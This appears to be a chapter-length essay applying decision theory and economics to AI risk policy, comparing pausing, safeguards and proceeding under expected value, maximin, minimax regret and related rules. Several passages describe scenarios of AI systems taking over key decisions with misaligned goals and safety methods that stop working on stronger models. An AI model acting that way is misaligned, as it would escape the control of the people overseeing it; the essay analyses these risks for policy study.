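*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) divides such a decision into two steps. The first is to drop every *dominated* option. An option is dominated if some other option does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. This step removes none of the three options here, because each is the best one in some state. The second step is to choose among the remaining options, and decision theorists disagree about how to do that.

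### What rough probabilities can settle

Compared with proceeding, safeguards cost 10 if AI is benign, gain 1,080 in the second state and make no difference in the third. If we leave the third state aside and call the probability of the second *p*, safeguards have the higher expected value when

1,080*p* > 10(1 − *p*), or *p* > 10/1,090 ≈ 0.9%.

Compared with safeguards, a pause costs 50 if AI is benign and gains 1,040 in the third state. If we leave the second state aside and call the probability of the third *q*, the pause is better when

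1,040*q* > 50(1 − *q*), or *q* > 50/1,090 ≈ 4.6%.

Taking all three states into account lowers both thresholds slightly.

If the government could say only that the second state has a probability between 2% and 20%, and the third between 1% and 10%, it would know that it shouldn't proceed without safeguards, but not whether to pause. More research on the second state would waste money, because no figure in that range would change the decision, but research on the third might be worth a great deal.

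The thresholds also depend on the payoffs, so two ministers who agree on every probability could still disagree about a pause. If safeguards cost 20 more than the table assumes, the first threshold rises from 0.9% to about 2.8%. Sarma and colleagues warn that such costs are easy to underestimate, because regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and nobody can count innovations that were never pursued. If a catastrophe counts as −10,000 instead of −1,000, the two thresholds fall to about 0.1% and 0.5%.

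### Maximin and minimax regret

A government that won't use probabilities could follow maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. The worst outcomes are −1,000 for proceeding, −1,000 for safeguards and 40 for the pause, so the government would pause. The statistician Abraham Wald studied this rule in 1950, and Gardiner defends it for the narrow set of cases that meet his conditions.

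A year later another statistician, Leonard Savage, criticised the rule's pessimism in a review of Wald's book and suggested judging options by their regret instead. An option's *regret* in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. *Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Regret | AI is benign | Safeguards suffice | Only a pause helps | Largest |
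|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 1,080 | 1,040 | 1,080 |
| Proceed with safeguards | 10 | 0 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| Pause | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 |

This rule also leads to the pause, but it does so because a mistaken pause gives up at most 60. Suppose that benign AI would end most diseases, so that proceeding is worth 2,000 in the first state and safeguards 1,990. A government that uses maximin would still pause, because the worst outcomes haven't changed. A government that minimises regret would choose safeguards, because their largest regret would be 1,040, compared with 1,960 for pausing. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which covers both rules in its discussion of climate policy, calls minimax regret the less conservative one. Cowen's claim that AI offers immense benefits therefore matters under minimax regret but not under maximin.

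Climate researchers already use minimax regret. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) averages over the uncertain parameters within each model of the climate and the economy. It then looks for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the rival models, because nobody agrees on how probable each one is. A government could divide the question of AI in the same way, using ordinary probabilities for how often auditors miss a fault, which it can learn from experience, and minimax regret for whether anyone can control systems that surpass people.

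Minimax regret also doesn't require first establishing that AI is dangerous. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) criticises the convention in medical research of testing new treatments with fixed error rates, 5% for one kind of error and 10–20% for the other, however much harm each error would do to patients. A government that refused to act until the danger passed such a test would make the same mistake, since in the table pausing needlessly loses 60, while failing to pause when only a pause would help loses 1,040.

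Under minimax regret, however, adding an option that the government rejects can change its choice among the others. For example, the government might also be able to run a crash programme to build AI as fast as possible, which yields 1,150 if AI is benign and −1,200 in either dangerous state. The programme's largest regret is 1,280, the highest of the four options, so the government rejects it. But adding it raises the largest regret of pausing to 1,110 and that of safeguards only to 1,060, so the government switches from the pause to safeguards. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) studies rules of this kind through their axioms, the general principles that each rule obeys. Many people would want a rule to obey the principle that adding a rejected option does not change the choice among the others.

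### Which states go on the list

Both rules also depend heavily on which states people include. Suppose the government dismisses the third state as science fiction and removes it. Safeguards then beat the pause in both remaining states, 90 to 40 and 80 to 40, so the pause is dominated and no sensible rule would recommend it. If the government puts the third state back, both rules recommend the pause again, whether that state has a probability of one in two or one in a trillion. Under either rule, the recommendation therefore depends on whether the third state meets Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic.

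Dominitz and Manski acknowledge this problem. A list of states that is too short makes good options look dominated, while one that is too long keeps bad options under consideration. They would like a "realistic" list but admit that nobody has said exactly what that means. In a later paper, *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026), they propose giving each state a weight from 0 to 1 instead of simply including or excluding it. Unlike probabilities, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so adding a new state leaves the weights of the others unchanged.

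To use the weights with minimax regret, the government multiplies each regret by the weight of its state. If the first two states count fully, it should pause only if the third has a weight above 60/1,040, or about 5.8%. In this example, that is close to the threshold of 4.6% under expected value. A government that gave up on probabilities would still have to argue about how much weight to give the third state.

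The same weights don't work with maximin. If the government decides that the third state is impossible and gives it a weight of 0, every option scores 0 there. The pause and safeguards then both have a lowest score of 0, so they rank equally under maximin, even though safeguards are better in both of the states that can happen. Dominitz and Manski reject weighted maximin partly because a state that everyone has ruled out can still affect the choice.

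### Only the best and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise between optimism and pessimism. A person picks a weight α between 0 and 1 for the best outcome of each option, gives the worst outcome the remaining weight, and chooses the option with the highest total:

- Proceed: 100α − 1,000(1 − α)
- Proceed with safeguards: 90α − 1,000(1 − α)
- Pause: 40

Proceeding without safeguards scores 10α higher than safeguards, where α is the government's degree of optimism. The two tie when α is 0, but pausing then scores far higher than either. A government that follows this rule therefore never chooses safeguards. It pauses until α reaches about 95%, and above that it proceeds without safeguards.

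Hurwicz's criterion has a serious defect here because it considers only the best and worst outcomes of each option. The case for safeguards is that they turn a catastrophe into a payoff of 80, though they lower the payoff by 10 if AI turns out to be benign. But 80 is neither the best nor the worst outcome of using safeguards, so the criterion ignores it. Safeguards would get the same score whether they failed in one of 100 kinds of dangerous world or in 99 of them. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) mentions variants in which the weights change with the size of the best and worst outcomes. These don't help, because proceeding has the same worst outcome as using safeguards and a better best outcome.

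Hurwicz's rule, which considers only an option's best and worst outcomes, can make sense for someone who is completely ignorant of the probabilities. Arrow and Hurwicz tried to characterise such ignorance in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, which its publisher put online in 2011. Someone this ignorant can't tell whether "safeguards suffice" is one state or a hundred, so the number of states in which an option does well should make no difference to her. Hurwicz's rule gives the same answer however finely she divides up the future, whereas dividing probability equally among the states does not. However, hardly anyone is so ignorant about AI. A person who thinks that audits would catch some dangerous models, and that this is worth paying for, already knows too much to use a rule that considers only the extremes.

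### The worst probability in a range

Most people who doubt single probability estimates would still accept a range. Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) gives a rule for choosing with such a range. The person calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. The rule is equivalent to maximizing ordinary expected value when the range contains a single probability, and to maximin when it contains every possible probability.

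A bet on a bent coin shows the appeal of judging each option by its lowest expected value. Suppose Ben thinks the coin's chance of heads is somewhere between 30% and 70%. For a bet that pays £100 on heads, the lowest expected value is £30, and the same is true of a bet on tails. If he tosses a fair coin to decide which side to bet on, his chance of winning is 50% however the bent coin is biased, so the expected value is £50. Gilboa and Schmeidler call the attitude behind such hedging *uncertainty aversion*. They proved that anyone who has it, and whose preferences also meet a few more conventional conditions, chooses as if by this rule.

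Back in the main example, suppose that the second state has a probability of at most 10% and the third of at most 2%. The worst case for safeguards is that both figures are at their upper limits:

88% × 90 + 10% × 80 − 2% × 1,000 = 67.2.

| Upper limits | Proceed | Proceed with safeguards | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second state 10%, third state 2% | −32 | 67.2 | 40 |
| Second state 10%, third state 10% | −120 | −20 | 40 |

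The government should choose safeguards under the lower maximum probability for the third state and pause under the higher one. The choice changes when the maximum is about 4.5%. The minimum probability has no effect, so a study that raised it from 0% to 1.5% would not change any number in the table.

This gives great power to whoever sets the upper limit. If the government used the highest estimate from any expert, one very frightened person could make it pause. It could instead ignore the highest quarter of the estimates, but then it would have to decide whom to ask. If it took the limit for the third state from the 2022 tournament's estimates of extinction through AI, it would choose safeguards using the superforecasters' 1% and a pause using the AI experts' 12%. Even these estimates are an imperfect fit, because they include extinctions that safeguards could have prevented. Forecasters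 seldom give a separate estimate of the danger that only a pause would remove, which is the probability that matters most in this example.

The theorem doesn't help the government choose a range either, because it derives the range from a person's preferences. A wide range may show that the person has little evidence, or only that she is cautious. A government that has to justify its range to citizens would do better to fix the procedure for setting the upper limit before anyone knows which policy the procedure will favour, and to state what evidence would lower the limit. If tests lowered the limit for the third state from 10% to 2%, companies could resume work with safeguards, so a company that wanted to resume would have a reason to help with the tests.

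### When the pause can fail too

The pause works in the first three states of the example. Cowen and other opponents of a pause deny that it would work, and a fourth state can represent their objection. In this state, the careful companies would have built safe AI if the government had let them continue, but a careless rival builds a dangerous system during the pause. Proceeding yields 100, safeguards yield 90, and the pause yields −1,000 because it ends in catastrophe.

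Every option now has a worst outcome of −1,000, so maximin no longer favors any of them. The government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes. These are −1,000 for proceeding, 80 for safeguards and 40 for the pause, so it would choose safeguards. But if someone splits the third state in two, according to whether the AI attacks through power grids or through disease, safeguards have two catastrophic outcomes and the pause has only one, so the government would pause even though it has learned nothing new about AI.

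Minimax regret still gives an answer. The government should choose safeguards, because their largest regret is 1,040 and the largest regret of pausing is now 1,100. If catastrophe came in the fourth state whatever the government did, no option would do better than another in that state, so none would cause any regret there, and the government should still pause. People who say that no option is safe may mean that a pause could cause a catastrophe or that it might fail to prevent one, but only the first is much of an argument against pausing.

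However, a small change in an ordinary benefit can reverse the choice between two possible catastrophes. If keeping ahead of the rival were worth 30 instead of 100, and 20 with safeguards, the largest regret of pausing would be 1,030 and the government should pause after all. The probabilities of the two catastrophes would not affect this choice. Under expected value, a pause can be better than safeguards only if the third state is more probable than the fourth. A government can sometimes judge which of two dangers is more probable even if it can't assign a probability to either.

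Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule also works with four states if people are willing to give a probability range for the new one. With the second and third states at up to 10% each, the worst case for safeguards was −20. The worst case for the pause falls below that only if the fourth state's probability could be above about 5.8%. An opponent of the pause would then need to argue that its danger could be that likely, not merely that some danger exists.

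Dangers that nobody has thought of could count for or against a pause. Dominitz and Manski represent them with a *residual state*, which covers everything not on the list of known possibilities. Nobody can specify payoffs for this state, so they ask only how much better or worse one option could be than another. They use this approach to interpret the precautionary principle, drawing on a paper by Grant and Quiggin. If people understand one option well but the other exposes them to surprises, and most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of the known risks alone will underestimate the harm from the second option.

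In the first two states, the pause is at most 50 worse than safeguards. Suppose that in the residual state, which covers unforeseen futures, the pause could be up to 1,000 better than safeguards but never worse. Under the weighted version of minimax regret, the government should then pause if the residual state has a weight above 5%. But if the pause could just as easily be 1,000 worse, the residual state never gives the government a reason to prefer it. Ignorance therefore supports precaution only if the precaution is the better understood option. That is plausible for delaying one model's release by a few months, but less so for a worldwide halt lasting decades, which no government has ever tried to enforce.

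### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Expected value has the opposite problem, because an unlikely danger can dominate every decision if it is bad enough. With a catastrophe valued at −1,000, a third state needed a probability of 4.6% to justify the pause. If the catastrophe is valued at −1 billion, a probability of about 1 in 20 million is enough.

The best-known argument of this kind is *Pascal's wager*. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if God is very unlikely to exist, because believers stand to gain infinite happiness. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. Some people there count extinction as an almost unlimited loss because everyone who might have lived in the future would never exist. On that view, preventing extinction would always be everyone's first priority, however small the risk.

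The philosopher Nick Bostrom showed in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009) that the problem doesn't require infinity. An unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him enormously the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but if he gives the promise even one chance in a trillion, the mugger can offer a quadrillion days of happy life, which is worth 1,000 days in expectation. Whenever Pascal lowers his credence, the mugger can raise the offer. Pascal therefore seems bound to pay, though nearly everyone thinks he would be a fool to do so.

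One reply to Pascal's mugging is that unlikely outcomes can count against an action as well as for it. A second stranger might punish Pascal just as severely for paying the first. A pause in AI development might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also delay an AI system that would have saved humanity from a different one. Anyone who appeals to vast stakes has to consider them on both sides, so they don't automatically justify precaution. The two sides need not be equal, though, and a slight difference in probability multiplied by an enormous stake can still produce an enormous difference in expected value.

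Another proposal is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. The naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 in 1777. He reasoned that this was roughly the chance that a man of 56 would die within a day, and that such a man doesn't worry about it. A threshold of this kind would protect Pascal from the mugger, but it creates difficulties of its own:

- *Division.* Any danger falls below the threshold once somebody splits it into enough separate scenarios, so the rule makes sense only for outcome classes.
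- *Numbers of people.* If each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying from some product, each of them could ignore it under Buffon's rule. A government that did the same would be ignoring about 400,000 expected deaths.
- *The jump at the threshold.* If a catastrophe would cost £100 trillion, a risk just above 1 in 10,000 has an expected cost of about £10 billion, and one just below it counts for nothing. A minute change in the estimate would decide whether to spend billions.
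- *Cheap protection.* Someone who treats a danger as impossible has no reason to spend even a penny on removing it.

A lower threshold would make some of these mistakes less serious, but nobody has found a principled reason to set it at any particular level. Most people who reject the mugger's offer are more confident that Pascal should keep his wallet than they are in any rule that explains why.

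Most published estimates of AI catastrophe are far too high for objections about tiny probabilities to apply. Even the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000. The exceptions include the quarter of superforecasters who gave figures close to zero, and the public's median of 1 in 30 million when people answered in the form "1 in X". Someone who accepts an estimate that low but still wants drastic measures because the future could contain trillions of people is making an argument like that of Pascal's mugger.

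Narayanan and Kapoor think that the published figures may be vast overestimates, and if the true risk is one in a million, the comparison with Pascal would be fair. But they hold that nobody can estimate the risk reliably, so they can't be confident that it is that low. They extend their warning about utility maximisation to catastrophes that would endanger billions of people without causing extinction, because even a 1% risk of one would seem to justify draconian measures. A 1% risk is too high for the comparison with Pascal, since a factory owner who buys sprinklers against a 1 in 200 chance of fire is acting reasonably. If the 1% is a bad estimate, the objection should be to the estimate.

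Sarma and colleagues have a related worry that people can defend almost any spending on precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe. That is true if nobody has to give a probability or a maximum loss, but giving both limits how much spending the argument can justify. Suppose in the original example that the second state has a probability of 2% and the third is impossible. Proceeding then has an expected value of 78, and safeguards would have an expected value of 99.8 if they cost nothing, so the government should pay at most 21.8 for them.

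A probability can also look Pascalian because it measures the effect of a single policy. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, one safety programme might lower it by only 0.005 percentage points, or 1 in 20,000. An official who ignores such small differences would reject the programme, even if 1,000 such programmes would together eliminate the risk.

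## How much reducing the risk is worth

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death, for example when they decide whether to rebuild a dangerous road junction. They use the *value of a statistical life*, which is the total a group of people would pay for a cut in risk that saves, on average, one of them. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $10 million. American agencies use similar figures. Nobody on an ordinary income could pay $10 million to escape certain death, so the method works only for small risks.

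At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth

1% × $10,000,000 = $100,000 per person,

and cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% is worth $10,000. A safety programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by only 0.005 percentage points would be worth $500 a head, or $150 billion in a country of 300 million people.

This calculation counts only people who are alive now. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that such a calculation is enough to justify far more spending on catastrophic risk. They think democratic governments can't use the argument from vast future populations, because it would also require extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

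### What the money buys

The economist Charles Jones builds on the same value of life in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that $100,000 is more than America produces per person in a year, but that it protects perhaps 40 remaining years of life. He also notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during the Covid pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

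His rough rule for how much to spend is

safety spending / consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a low guess. An average American's remaining life is worth about 180 times a year's consumption. With a 1% risk of extinction, the amount worth spending is therefore 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of a year's consumption.

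In his fuller model, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

| Change to the assumptions | Best yearly spending, % of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2 |
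| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 |

Doubts about whether safety spending works can lower the amount worth spending as much as doubts about the danger can. If the risk were only 0.1%, or the spending were five times less effective, the best amount to spend would be zero. Doubts about effectiveness are also harder to settle, because nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces the risk, and Jones's figures for this are guesses.

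Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third.

Each run gives the best choice for a government that knows the figures, so a government that doesn't know them can't conclude that it has a one in three chance of being right to spend nothing. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. A government that knew which would spend either nothing or 23.2%, an average of 11.6%. One that had to decide before finding out should spend 15.8%, the same as if it knew that the risk was 1%, because in Jones's equations the expected benefit of each dollar depends on the average risk. So uncertainty about the size of the danger is a reason to spend less only if it lowers the average risk. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an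 interview for Stanford's business school, that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) had earlier asked when people should use a dangerous AI at all. He supposes that it makes consumption grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, and that each year of use has a 1% chance of ending humanity. An average American values a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from one more year of AI is 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and the gain is 10%, so people should continue. As they get richer, they value life more highly compared with consumption, and they should stop once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

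How soon they reach that point depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount, they should use the AI for 40 years, ending up 55 times richer after accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling improves life only half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. Under this second assumption, even infinite wealth would raise the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7 on Jones's scale, and an improvement of at most a sixth doesn't justify much risk.

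If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI brings an expected loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so people should never start using it, even under the assumption that favours AI most. Jones says he made up both risk figures. A government that finds them equally likely faces an average risk of 1.5%. The expected loss from a year of AI is then 9%, which is less than the 10% gain, so the government should start using AI but stop after about seven years, instead of the 40 years that a 1% risk would justify.

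Jones then considers an AI that poses a single risk at the moment people adopt it, and calculates the largest risk worth taking.

| How much each doubling of consumption improves life | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost as much as the one before | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer lives make such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way extra money does. In the last column people live to 200 on average instead of 100, and many would accept a considerable risk for that. The table is for an average American. Poorer people would accept a higher risk and richer people a lower one, so any single limit would be too strict for some and too lax for others. Someone unsure of the risk should compare the limit with their mean estimate, not their median.

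Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for dangers that appear late. They ask whether AI will be able to do every economically valuable task better than people, whether it will then take over the main decisions, whether its goals will be wrong from the start, and, if not, whether it will fail to correct them when circumstances change. They call a person who answers 50% to all four "radically agnostic". That person's chance of doom is

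0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 19%.

As with any product of guesses near 50%, the result depends heavily on how the questions are divided. But Growiec and Prettner's illustrations usefully show that similar totals can come with different risks from building the AI. In another of them, such AI is certain to arrive but takes over only 30% of the time, and the chance of doom is again about 20%. People deciding whether to build the AI need to know the risk if they do build it. That is still about 20% in this illustration, but it is 37.5% for the agnostic, whose total included a 50% chance that the AI would never exist.

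Growiec and Prettner also assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because human decisions would otherwise slow it down, so the greatest benefits come only with the danger. They conclude that a planner with a realistic dislike of risk would pay a great deal to remove the danger, and might refuse to build the AI if some of it remained. Pethokoukis (2025), in *The economics of AI apocalypse*, reports that in an early version of their paper the largest tolerable risk was below 1 in 100,000. With a limit that low, only someone almost certain that AI is safe could recommend building it, so a government could decide against it without knowing whether the risk is 0.4% or 20%.

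The limits in Jones's table are thousands of times higher, though he has no evidence about AI that Growiec and Prettner lack. Pethokoukis objects that their conclusions rest on unprovable assumptions about risk and the value of the future, and that slightly different assumptions would lead to different advice. The gap between the two models supports his objection. The gap matters less for safety spending than for the decision to build, because both models support spending far more than the $50 million that Pethokoukis reports as the early version's figure for 2020.

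### Waiting in order to learn

In these models people choose once and learn nothing afterwards. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analyzed the decision whether to develop wild land. Developers who wait can still build next year, but once they build, nobody can restore the land. If people may learn in the meantime how much the land is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, now usually called *option value*, even for people with no special fear of loss.

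Suppose a new AI system has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Launching it would bring £10 trillion if it is safe and cost £100 trillion if it is dangerous. Waiting a year would cost £0.5 trillion.

| Choice | Expected value, £ trillion |
|---|---|
| Launch now | 95% × 10 − 5% × 100 = 4.5 |
| Wait, and learn for certain whether it is dangerous | 95% × 10 − 0.5 = 9.0 |
| Wait, with a test that catches half of all dangerous systems | 95% × 10 − 2.5% × 100 − 0.5 = 6.5 |
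| Wait, and learn nothing | 4.5 − 0.5 = 4.0 |

If the test is perfect, waiting is better whenever the chance of danger is above 0.5%, so a government doesn't need a precise estimate to see that it should wait. But waiting loses its advantage if the government learns nothing during the year or if the launch is reversible. If people could switch off a dangerous system after losing only £5 trillion, launching now would be worth £9.25 trillion, slightly more than waiting for a perfect test.

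Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. In their main example, the technology has a 20% chance of leading to a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology then could not switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

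In the model, the chance of a disaster falls with each year that passes without one, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth by 1.8 points. Adoption should be slower in the second case because the damage grows with the technology's power. Faster growth also puts more of the benefits in the distant future, so a short delay loses a smaller share of them.

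Uncertainty about the amount of damage justifies delaying adoption further. Even if the expected damage is small, a chance that it will be large is a reason to wait, because industries can adopt the technology later but may not be able to abandon it once they have. Private companies will adopt it too early if they bear only part of the harm.

The 40-year result depends on invented figures and shouldn't guide policy directly. The model also assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. That may be true of dangers that researchers can test for in a laboratory, but people will discover others only by using AI. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this might justify early trials in a few industries. Trials are easiest to defend where people could undo the results, and they wouldn't help with a danger that is fatal the first time it appears.

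### What waiting costs

Delaying AI also means more people die before its medical advances arrive. If a successful AI would halve a death rate of 1% a year, as in Jones's table, each year of delay adds half a percentage point to every living person's chance of dying. For people alive today, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about half a percentage point. The required reduction is smaller if the AI might not deliver the medical advances. It is smaller still if we count future generations, because a late cure would hardly affect them but extinction would prevent them from ever living.

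Jones's limit of 29% compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. Suppose the risk is 25% today and ten years of safety research would cut it to 5%. Waiting would expose each person to about a 5% chance of dying during the delay, but it would reduce the extinction risk by 20 percentage points. People should wait in this case, even though 25% is below the limit. Jones acknowledges that he left out the option of delay. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* adds it to his model, along with growth that doesn't depend on AI, and finds that such growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

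Precaution can also discourage inventions that nobody meant to stop. Gans (2024) cites research by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, which found that patenting fell by 35% after a court case or law threatened to extend manufacturers' liability.

Pethokoukis thinks that Growiec and Prettner neglect other dangers that AI might help to prevent, such as pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. Cowen's claim that the old stability is ending anyway could strengthen this objection. Growiec and Prettner quote an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that humanity has about a 16.7% chance of extinction by 2100, of which AI accounts for 10 percentage points. On these figures, even if AI removed every other danger, it would add more risk (10 points) than it removed (less than 7). Someone who thinks that AI adds only 1 point would conclude that it reduces the total risk, provided that it would remove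 the other dangers.

A rival can remove the benefit of waiting. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), two competitors race for a prize that goes almost entirely to the winner, and a disaster would ruin both. Suppose each expects that if it waits, the other will launch with the same 10% chance of disaster. Waiting then leaves a competitor with the same danger and no prize, so it launches, and it would still launch if the disaster were twice as bad. Tan calls the conditions in which both launch at an expected loss the "suicide region" and finds that this region grows as the disaster gets worse.

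This explains why a company might race towards something it fears, but only if its rival will launch regardless. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon studied competitors who had not yet started racing, and found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. Company leaders did endorse a slower pace after July's attack, but they gave up little by doing so. Waiting keeps its full value if both competitors wait, so rivalry is a much stronger argument against one company or country stopping alone than against a joint delay.

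Finally, a pause can also be irreversible. Officials who enforce a temporary ban and voters who get used to it may keep it after the evidence has changed. In the example of the £10 trillion system, suppose a pause might become permanent and lose all the benefits. With a perfect test, waiting is still better than launching if the chance of this is below 50%. With the test that catches half of all dangerous systems, the limit falls to about 31%. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it therefore has a higher option value than one that lasts until they repeal it.

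### Whether safety work can backfire

All these calculations assume that safety work reduces the expected harm. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, challenge that assumption with an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Sooner or later an AI system will fail badly enough to kill at least 10,000 people.
2. A stronger system can be expected to do more damage when it fails.
3. Safety work puts off the first such failure, and AI grows stronger in the meantime.
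4. So safety work makes the expected outcome worse, and people shouldn't do it.

Some people compare reducing the risk to helping a climber who is bound to fall, because the help only makes her fall from higher up. Flood defences sometimes work this way. A wall that keeps out small floods encourages people to build houses behind it, so a flood that comes over the top destroys more.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on the first step. Let *s* be the chance that safety work prevents the disaster altogether, and suppose that otherwise it delays the disaster and makes it *k* times as bad. Safety work then reduces the expected harm if

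(1 − *s*) × *k* < 1, or *s* > 1 − 1/*k*.

If delay makes the disaster twice as bad, safety work needs more than a 50% chance of preventing it to be worth the delay. If delay makes it only 10% worse, a chance of about 9% is enough. Cappelen and colleagues think lasting success is very unlikely, because safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and preventing every disaster takes far more precision than causing one. They may be right that the chance is low, but a low chance is enough when delay makes the disaster only slightly worse.

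For extinction, *k* can hardly rise above 1, because a system that kills everyone in 2060 does no more damage than one that does so in 2040, and people get 20 more years. Cappelen and colleagues concede that a maximum level of harm would limit their argument, but suggest that AI might do something worse than kill everyone. Unless it could, the argument applies mainly to disasters that humanity would survive. It has some force in those cases, because an early accident might be smaller and people might learn from it.

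The best reply is that the third step fails for safeguards that stop AI from growing stronger. A test that keeps a dangerous model from being released, or a halt to training, does not help anyone build a more powerful system. It is like persuading the climber to stay on a low ledge. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of research as a policy that might follow from their argument. They also accept that some measures both prevent failures and make them less severe, which makes it less clear that a later failure would be worse.

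Their argument is still a serious warning about work that makes AI easier to sell without making more capable models safe. Suppose a company finds a way to make today's models obedient, customers trust those models and pay for stronger ones, and the method stops working on the stronger ones. The research would have prevented small accidents, but it would also have helped fund the models that caused a large one. A government that funds such research therefore has a reason to require companies to show that the method works on each stronger model before relying on it.

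## Policies that can be defended without agreeing on the risk

Any calculation of what safety is worth depends on the size of the danger, and people who have studied AI for years still disagree about that by a factor of 100 or more. Governments can't count on that disagreement ending, but they can look for policies that people will support for different reasons, just as neighbours who disagree about whether the river will flood may all want the drains cleared.

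Narayanan and Kapoor propose policies of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect it to change society greatly but over decades, because companies need time to build products, reorganise work and show that a system is reliable. They also expect people to stay in control of AI. They present this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They want governments to reduce uncertainty, make society more resilient, and reject *nonproliferation*, which means policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI.

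"AI as Normal Technology" argues that people who disagree about AI risk can't simply compromise on policy, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Limiting powerful AI to a few closely watched companies seems safer if the threat is a superintelligent system, but it is part of the danger if the threat is people using AI to rob, spy on or dominate one another.

Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an asteroid to argue for reducing uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether it would hit was already determined, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They include catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage against its makers' intentions. Nuclear war is different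 because no amount of research will show that its probability is zero.

The comparison is a good argument for research, but research could also show that the danger is real. The astronomers also knew exactly what to measure, whereas nobody has described an experiment that would prove that the risk from AI is zero.

Some of the questions Narayanan and Kapoor want answered are easier, such as how criminals actually use AI. They say very little is known about this because the main database of incidents relies on news reports. They would also weigh every AI policy partly by its effect on the evidence available. For example, open models, which anyone can download, are easier for outside researchers to study, but a company can more easily monitor how people use a model that stays on its own computers.

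### Resilience against nonproliferation

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures that would build it into four groups:

- *Protecting society in general*, for example by supporting a free press and fair labour markets.
- *Building the capacity to make good policy*, through research on risks, technical experts in government, international cooperation and transparency rules for developers.
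- *Defending against harm whatever AI becomes*, through early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for the people who secure software.
- *Spreading AI and its oversight widely*, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

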